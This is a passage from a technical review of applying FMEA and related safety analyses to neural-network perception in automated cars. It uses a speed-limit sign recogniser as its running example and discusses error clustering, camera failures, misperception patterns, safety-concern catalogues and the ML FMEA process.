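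Campean and colleagues report that drivers complain of dangerously harsh braking after the second error, when the car detects a limit that is too low. An accuracy test counts each misreading as one error, whichever kind it is. If retraining replaced ten misreadings of the second kind with ten of the first, accuracy would stay the same but the risk would rise.

### From single frames to whole approaches

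Accuracy does not give the occurrence rating either. Suppose the recogniser misses the sign in 1% of all frames, and each sign appears in ten frames as the car approaches. The probability of missing the sign altogether depends on how the errors cluster:

| How the 1% arises | Probability of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| Every frame fails independently with probability 0.01 | 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ |
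| Glare on 2% of approaches makes half of their frames fail at random | 0.02 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Glare on 1% of approaches makes all of their frames fail | 10⁻² |

All three recognisers have the same accuracy per frame, but a driver who passes 1,000 signs a year would experience practically no total misses with the first and about ten with the third. The team therefore has to rate occurrence per approach and keep the frames of each approach together in its test data.

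Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in *MTBF Model for AVs* when they estimated the mean time between collisions for automated vehicles. They multiplied the rate of dangerous perception errors by the probability of being in a traffic situation where such an error causes a collision. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the academic lidar detector they tested made three dangerous misses, which lasted 17 frames in total.

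Counting frames gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "errors/second") and a mean time between severe collisions of about 25 minutes. Counting the three misses instead would make that time nearly six times as long. Neither figure describes a production car, but the result depends heavily on the unit of counting. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives the same error rate for one miss of 500 frames as for a hundred misses of five frames each.

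### Camera failures and simulated drives

Errors that persist across consecutive frames can also start in the camera. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, carried out an FMEA of the camera's lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. From this and a literature review, they identified 26 failures, including dirt, rain, ice, condensation, a scratched lens, dead pixels and missing noise reduction. Each results in an altered image or no image.

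Ceccarelli and Secci assigned no risk ratings because they had no reference data for credible ones. They measured the failures' effects by applying 130 variants to street images and running six object detectors on the altered images. On clean images, the detectors' average precision for boxes drawn around cars was 86% to 90%. This score reflects both missed and false detections.

| Failure | Average precision |
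|---|---|
| 500 dead pixels | 84% instead of 88% for the worst-affected detector |
| Dirt on the lens | Within three points of the clean score, averaged over the variants |
| Flare | 57% instead of 89% for the worst-affected detector |
| Rain on the lens | 21% instead of 88% in the worst case |
| Strong colour fringes with blur | 1% instead of 87% in the worst case |

A trained agent then drove in a simulator with 17 of the variants, steering by its front camera alone. It made 150 runs with each variant and 150 with clean images, for a total of 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of driving. The agent had four collisions with clean images, five with one dead pixel and six with faint stripes across the image. Blur, heavy noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the worst failures. Most collisions happened in turns, where the agent could often still detect a vehicle ahead but could no longer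 work out its path. Some runs with a black image succeeded because the road was straight and empty, so a drive without a collision is weak evidence that the perception worked.

The percentages are outdated, since they come from older public detectors and a single simulated agent. Engineers can still use the failure list, and they can still inject failures to find out what to write in the effect column. However, the analysis covers the camera's parts, and none of the 26 failures is in the network.

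### The missing step from vehicle to component

Even a well-measured error rate is useful only if the team knows what rate is acceptable. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, the AI team received that rate from the vehicle-level analysis. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle's risk target down into error rates for the AI component. They add that ISO 21448 calls for this step but is vague about how to do it.

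The objection from Werling and colleagues comes from practice, as their framework supported the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road until the car asks them to take over. The objection is limited to Level 3 and above because the driver is the fallback at lower levels. In their example of a lane-keeping assistant, a simple limit on steering prevents violent movements without complex perception. The carmaker can then show in road tests that the remaining failures are rare enough, for instance one in 1,000 hours.

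The driver is also the fallback for the speed-limit function, and a cap on acceleration could serve the same purpose as the steering limit. At 1 m/s², a car following a wrong speed limit gains 18 km/h in five seconds, which gives an attentive driver time to brake.

For higher levels, Werling and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of each component and calculate its effect on the vehicle. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively, so their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The probability that the car fails to brake is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

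The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume because camera, lidar and radar work differently. If something blinded two of them together in one encounter in 10,000, the true probability would be about ten times the estimate. A test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case.

Oboril and colleagues also work backwards through their model to derive a target for the perception system. To achieve a million hours between severe collisions on German motorways, the system may make no more than about five dangerous misses per million hours. The calculation assumes that perception errors are independent of the traffic situation. The target is also hard to compare with test results while a single long miss counts as many errors.

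### Misperception patterns

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, had already proposed a safety argument that connects the two levels and takes account of repeated errors. A misperception is an output that differs from the correct description of the scene. A misperception pattern describes a set of drives that contain such outputs, for example "misses the car ahead in at least 14 frames". For each scenario in which a pattern can cause a crash, three factors multiply:

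P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

The team adds up the results for all identified scenarios, plus a residual for unidentified ones. It can also start with a permitted total and divide it among the scenarios, which yields the component targets that Werling and colleagues miss. After retraining the network, engineers mainly have to recalculate the middle factor.

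In the case study, an automated car in a small city approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Its lidar detector processes ten frames a second, and a tracker retains the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Physical analysis and simulation showed that a crash requires at least five further frames without braking. The hazardous pattern is therefore at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

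| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on the probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The bound is about 10⁻⁴ per approach when weighted by how often each type of scene occurs. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but account for 89% of the bound. The bound is high because 67 frames leave a wide margin of error, not because the detector performed worse in crowded scenes, so more test data might reduce it without any change to the network.

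Salay and colleagues assume that there is a junction every 500 metres with a stopped car at each one, and that every hazardous pattern ends in a crash. This gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the bound is equivalent to one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. The true rate could be far lower because both assumptions are pessimistic.

A third assumption, that the detector misses each frame independently, is optimistic. Salay and colleagues concede that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame will probably miss it in all later frames. If one stopped vehicle in 10,000 were invisible to the detector, the bound would double. They also leave the residual open. As a possible basis for it, they mention an American catalogue of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, but those crashes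 involved human drivers, and automated cars may crash in other ways.

FMEA has a limited role in this argument. The team has to show that the pattern includes every misperception that could cause a crash in the scenario, and Salay and colleagues suggest fault trees or FMEA as evidence. They also mention CFMEA, a version of FMEA for classifiers that Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published in 2019. The case study uses physics and simulation instead, so it does not test CFMEA.

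For the speed-limit function, the scenario could be a pedestrian crossing the road in a 30 zone, and the pattern could be a reading of 80 in enough frames for the cruise control to adopt it. A late detection of a stopped car can still help because the car remains in view, but no later frame can correct a misread sign once the vehicle has passed it. The wrong limit may then last until the next sign.

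### Error sequences in STEAM and MoSAFE

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) extends the idea from perception to the whole driving system. STEAM refines the causal chain of ISO 21448 by replacing the single wrong output with a sequence of errors over time. The MoSAFE method identifies which sequences are hazardous by working backwards from the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, through the planner and the tracker, to the detector.

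Their main example is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 54 km/h and has to brake. Missed detections interrupt the braking, and the total length of the interruptions limits how severe the crash can be:

| Total interruption | Highest possible severity class |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | S0 |
| Over 2.29 to 2.76 s | S1 |
| Over 2.76 to 3.57 s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | S3 |

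"Vehicle not detected" is too coarse for one FMEA row, because the failure can have no effect or a fatal one depending on how long it lasts. The row should state the duration.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method with real driving software in a detailed simulator. Their model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. They ran 100 simulations for each of five longer sequences. There were no collisions with 23 missed frames, collisions in 17% of runs with 24, and collisions in every run with 27. The model's prediction was conservative because it assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can while braking is interrupted. With no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate at 23 missed frames could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The simulations covered only one scenario with one vehicle.

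The backward analysis stops at the network because nobody can calculate which images would make it miss 24 frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore propose dividing driving conditions into classes, for example by vehicle type and weather, and measuring the rate of hazardous sequences in each class. They argue that finding the triggering conditions, as ISO 21448 requires, may be neither feasible nor necessary to assure safety.

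Even with representative test drives, a good average across a large class can hide a rare trigger of missed detections, such as low sun. A statistical limit on misses can hold without anyone knowing the trigger, but knowing it helps engineers decide what to change.

The method is also unsuitable for driving systems that consist mainly of neural networks. People cannot fully interpret the signals that these networks pass to each other, so engineers cannot specify which signals would be errors.

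## Causes in the network, the data and the training process

In the FMEA row for the connector, the cause was a corroded pin, which a mechanic can find and replace. The failure "reads 50 as 80" has no obvious cause to enter. The misreading results from a huge number of learned weights acting together, and an engineer who inspects them will not find one that represents mistaking a faded 5 for an 8.

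Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch conclude in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) that finding the causes of a network's failures is difficult and sometimes infeasible, which impedes methods such as fault tree analysis. They argue that an engineer looks for weaknesses in terms of lighting, objects and their positions, whereas a network learns correlations between pixel values and labels, so its weak spots may not correspond to anything a person would think of.

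The column still needs an entry, because the remedy depends on the cause. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that very different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output. A malicious sticker and low sun might both make the network read a 50 speed-limit sign as an 80, but training it on images of stickers may not prevent the error in low sun. A team can look for the cause in a catalogue of known weaknesses or in the steps it took to develop the model.

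### A catalogue of safety concerns

Willers and colleagues call the entries in their catalogue safety concerns. A safety concern is an underlying issue that either leads directly to a functional insufficiency or makes the system hard to assess. They listed nine. Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, expanded the list to fourteen and sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Safety concerns | Driving example |
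|---|---|---|
| Operating environment | Conditions that nobody can fully specify, gaps in coverage, changes over time | Electric scooters appear after the training data was recorded, and the network takes their riders for pedestrians |
| Data | Leakage between datasets, poor labels, bias, mismatch with the target domain | Nearly identical frames from one drive end up in both the training and the test data |
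| Network characteristics | Side effects of design choices, unreliable confidence, brittleness, incomprehensibility | The network detects an object only sporadically in a short video, although the images hardly change |
| Evaluation | Misaligned intentions and results, metrics that ignore safety, unknown behaviour in rare cases | A missed pedestrian 500 metres away counts as much as one directly in front of the car |

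Six of the original nine concerns are unchanged. The broadest, that the data may be a poor approximation of the real world, was split into four. Abrecht and colleagues also added two, one of which covers choices made while building the model, such as the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. The 2020 list had treated training as a black box. A standard loss function gives all misclassifications the same weight, although mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers of a sign recogniser could penalise reading 50 as 80 more heavily than reading 80 as 50, but they would then have to check whether other readings got worse.

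If the recogniser misreads faded "50" speed-limit signs in low sun, the catalogue lists several possible causes for the team to check. The training set may contain too few such signs, or annotators may have labelled them wrongly. A slight change in brightness may also be enough to change the reading. The team also has to ask why its tests did not reveal the problem. Most test images may show clean signs.

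Several of these can be true at once, and the catalogue does not show which one caused a particular error. To find out, the team has to change something, for instance by adding low-sun images and retraining. Even a clear improvement is only moderately strong evidence, because retraining alters the whole network. Abrecht and colleagues exclude networks that assign a single category to a whole image, so their catalogue covers a network that finds signs in a street scene but, strictly speaking, not a second network that reads the cropped sign. Most of the concerns plausibly apply to both.

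Unreliable confidence scores affect the detection rating as well as the cause. Willers and colleagues report that networks tend to be overconfident, and that a common type of network can be arbitrarily confident about inputs far from its training data. If a team has the car ignore any reading with a confidence below 90%, the wrong reading of 80 could still pass the check unless the team has first calibrated the scores. Abrecht and colleagues warn that calibration degrades on unfamiliar data.

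### Risk ratings for five limitations

The catalogue has no ratings, so a team cannot use it to decide where to start. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates five limitations of perception networks: their lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. The ratings cover only camera-based perception in cars with at least Level 3 automation.

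Their workflow runs two analyses side by side. One is the hazard analysis of ISO 26262. The other is the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, which rates the impact of an attack and how feasible it is. Both start from the same description of the perception module. The hazard analysis ends in safety goals, and the threat analysis in decisions about how to treat each risk. One row of the threat analysis looks like this:

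| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limitation | Lack of robustness |
| Threat | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road |
| Impact | High, because of a potential crash |
| Feasibility | Medium, because the attacker has to get physically close |
| Risk | High |
| Treatment | Physical robustness and adversarial training, in which the network also learns from manipulated images |

The matching hazard is a misclassification that makes the car behave unsafely, and the safety goal is to keep perception robust against such manipulation. Five of the nine threats in the analysis are high-risk, and all five come from poor generalisation or poor robustness. The only low-risk threat is a delay in passing perception outputs to the planner.

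Some of the ratings are hard to compare. Feasibility should express how easily an attacker could succeed, but an unfamiliar object that makes the network fail is rated "medium" on the grounds that such inputs are rare. That reason concerns frequency and would apply even if no attacker were involved. Lack of explainability also differs in kind from the other four problems. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that it is not directly hazardous. It can keep engineers from noticing why the network misreads a sign, but it does not cause the misreading, so an FMEA team would take it into account under detection.

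Pavlitska and colleagues state that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or an expert panel. The ratings also apply to perception networks in general. A developer can use them to decide what to investigate first, but still has to measure how badly each limitation affects its own sign recogniser.

### Training as a production process

Manufacturers have long used process FMEA to analyse how they make a product. For the connector, it might list "pin not fully inserted" as a failure of an assembly step. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to developing a machine-learning model. They work mainly at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, and at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company.

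They divide the ML pipeline into eleven steps:

1. Data requests
2. Data collection
3. Data import
4. Data validation
5. Preprocessing
6. Training
7. Tuning
8. Model analysis
9. Deployment
10. Model validation
11. Feedback from use

For the sign recogniser, the developers would first decide which signs, countries and weather conditions it must cover. They would then record images with test cars, import them into a common store, check for corrupt files or dirty lenses, and convert the images to a uniform format. After training the model, they would adjust settings such as the learning rate and study the remaining errors. They would then move the model from the cloud to the car's processor, where memory and computing power are limited, and test it again on unseen data. Once customers are driving with it, the developers would monitor whether its performance gets worse.

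For each step, Schmitt and colleagues list possible failures and practices that reduce them. Three examples:

| Step | What can go wrong | Possible consequence | Recommended practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Incomplete or insufficient collection | Gaps in the training set | Sample a wide variety of scenarios, including rare ones |
| Data validation | Anomalies go unnoticed | Bias and poorer performance | Check automatically for outliers, missing values and duplicates |
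| Preprocessing | Wrong normalisation or scaling | Distorted relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering, the construction of useful input variables |

The accompanying open-source template turns this list into an FMEA table. It keeps the usual columns for severity, occurrence, detection, recommended actions and the person responsible. It also ranks rows by RPN, which the 2019 automotive handbook had already replaced with Action Priority. Four columns come adapted and pre-filled: the pipeline step, the model's failure mode, its causes in the pipeline, and the current best practice or process control.

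Guide words help the team think of causes, much as they do in HAZOP. In the preprocessing step, "missing" suggests poor handling of missing values, "incorrect" suggests wrong scaling, and "too little" suggests inadequate feature engineering. All three are causes of the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing". This is a failure of the step, although the failure-mode column is supposed to hold failures of the model. A team that wants to connect the table to its perception FMEA should therefore add the model's wrong output, such as "reads 50 as 80".

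### From a data gap to a misread sign

As an example of the data-collection row, suppose the test cars record most of their images around midday in summer. The training set contains few faded signs in low sun, so the network learns to separate 5 from 8 mainly on clear, high-contrast digits. On a winter afternoon, it reads a faded 50 sign as 80, and the cruise control adopts the wrong limit.

Schmitt and colleagues recommend that data requests specify constraints such as place, season, time of day and precipitation. In this case, the row would give the team a concrete measure, a minimum number of sign images for each combination of sun angle and sign condition.

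Torc's *TruckDrive*, a dataset for self-driving lorries, illustrates how much the choice of data may matter. Most existing driving datasets cover distances of up to about 100 metres, because they come from cities. Beyond 150 metres, the performance of leading models on 3D perception tasks falls by between 31% and 99%. Distant objects are harder to perceive whatever the training data, so missing data probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

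A process analysis can also prevent a wrong diagnosis. In a June 2025 webinar, published as Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, the developers described SOTIF analyses that simply recommend improving the training data. But the images may be adequate, and the cause may be a systematic annotation error. If annotators had labelled faded 50 signs as 80, collecting more such images and labelling them the same way would reinforce the mistake.

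ISO/PAS 8800 covers such questions in the dataset safety analysis in clause 11.4.3. The first five steps of the ML FMEA can supply material for this analysis. If it finds that low-sun images are missing, the correction depends on whether nobody requested them, the test cars failed to record them, or a filter removed them later, and the process table helps the team determine which of these happened.

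The ML FMEA also responds to two other documents. According to Schmitt and colleagues, Annex D of ISO 21448 describes the need to analyse the offline training process, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, lists FMEA "at the process level". They found little guidance in either document on how to do such an analysis.

Rating how often each cause occurs is harder than listing the causes. In a factory, engineers can count how often a step goes wrong. If a machine inserts one pin in 10,000 badly, about ten of 100,000 cars have a bad connector. A training pipeline produces one model, which the carmaker copies into every car. If the training set lacks images of faded signs in low sun, all 100,000 cars have the same weakness. An occurrence rating for "insufficient data collected" could refer to the share of projects with this gap, the share of needed images that are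 missing or the share of drives on which the gap matters, and each would give a different number.

### The 2026 revision

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduces severity, occurrence and detection criteria tailored to machine learning, to resolve ambiguities that arose when teams applied the traditional ratings to model development. It also adds two stages to the pipeline and illustrates their use with autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot.

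A new "Step Zero" defines the problem and includes a hazard analysis of the whole system. The hazard analysis is important because a data engineer cannot tell from the pipeline alone whether a misread sign is a nuisance or a danger. The developers had already explained at the webinar that severity ratings come from the system-level FMEA.

The other addition, now called Step 5, covers the construction of the ground truth, the answers that developers treat as correct in training and testing. For systems that learn by trial and error, it covers the reward signal instead. The original eleven steps had no separate step for labelling, even though Willers and colleagues had identified label quality as a safety concern. Wrong labels are especially dangerous when they affect both training and test data. If both sets label faded 50 signs as 80, the network learns the error and the test counts it as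 correct, so a more dangerous recogniser would get a higher accuracy score.

The revision also maps the documents that an ML FMEA produces to requirements in five publications: ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO/IEC TR 5469, ISO/TS 5083 (a specification on the safety of automated driving systems) and UL 4600 (an American standard for evaluating autonomous products). This mapping should save work in preparing for an assessment. The 2025 paper made a looser claim about ISO/PAS 8800, which it cited as still under development.

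The abstract calls the method "proven" and "practice-driven", but it gives no figure for errors avoided, defects found or time saved. The 2025 paper contained no such evidence either and left the proof of concept to future work. Two months after presenting the paper, Torc said it had been trying the method on one of its own models for several months.

### A good process and a bad model

At the webinar, the developers said the method rests on the idea that a quality process should lead to a quality model. That is reasonable in manufacturing, where engineers can measure a finished part against its drawing. The link is weaker for a neural network because, as Abrecht and colleagues explain, the training data, loss function and architecture do not fully specify the resulting model. Two networks can score equally well and still have different hidden weaknesses. One recogniser might spread its errors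 evenly over all signs while another makes most of them on faded 50 signs, even if the team followed every recommended practice for both.

A completed FMEA table therefore puts no upper limit on the network's error rate. If the team checks a random sample of 1,000 labels and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all labels are wrong, but it still does not know how often the network will misread a sign. When someone at the webinar asked how to judge whether the mitigations were rigorous enough, one of the developers replied that the FMEA itself would not help with that. The hazard analysis of the system has to determine the required rigour.

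Many rows also restate what competent machine-learning engineers already do, such as using separate test data, looking at more than one metric and monitoring the model after release. Schmitt and colleagues accept that experts typically know these measures, but argue that teams tend to use them only once performance has fallen short, and that the FMEA makes them consider the measures in advance. That could be valuable in a large organisation, where the people who request images may never meet those who label them. Some rows are specific enough to settle a design question. For example, one recommends switching off online learning so that a model cannot change in the car after validation.

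Other rows need work before a perception team can use them. The template's remedy for inadequate feature engineering is to document all transformations, which makes the problem easier to trace but does not solve it. Feature engineering is also a minor concern for an image-recognition network, which learns most of its features itself. For an unsuitable choice of algorithm, the 2025 paper recommends optimising the settings, which cannot make the algorithm suitable. The webinar's better advice was to define the problem clearly, document the available data and compare several models.

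At the webinar, the developers described the ML FMEA as one part of a safety case, alongside simulation, test-track trials and drives on public roads. Those activities provide evidence about the finished model, while the FMEA supports the claim that the team developed it properly. They also said it does not replace the hazard analysis and is no "silver bullet" for unknown scenarios. Its most convincing benefit may be better communication between model developers and safety assessors, who often misunderstand each other, according to Torc. An assessor can see from a familiar table which risks the team has considered and where a measure is missing.

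Most judgements of these benefits so far come from people who developed the method. TÜV Rheinland's involvement is only a limited outside check, because its co-author, Bodo Seifert, worked at Torc until about a year before the webinar. Researchers could test the template independently by planting known defects in a training pipeline, such as mislabelled signs or test images copied from the training set, and comparing how many defects teams find with and without it.
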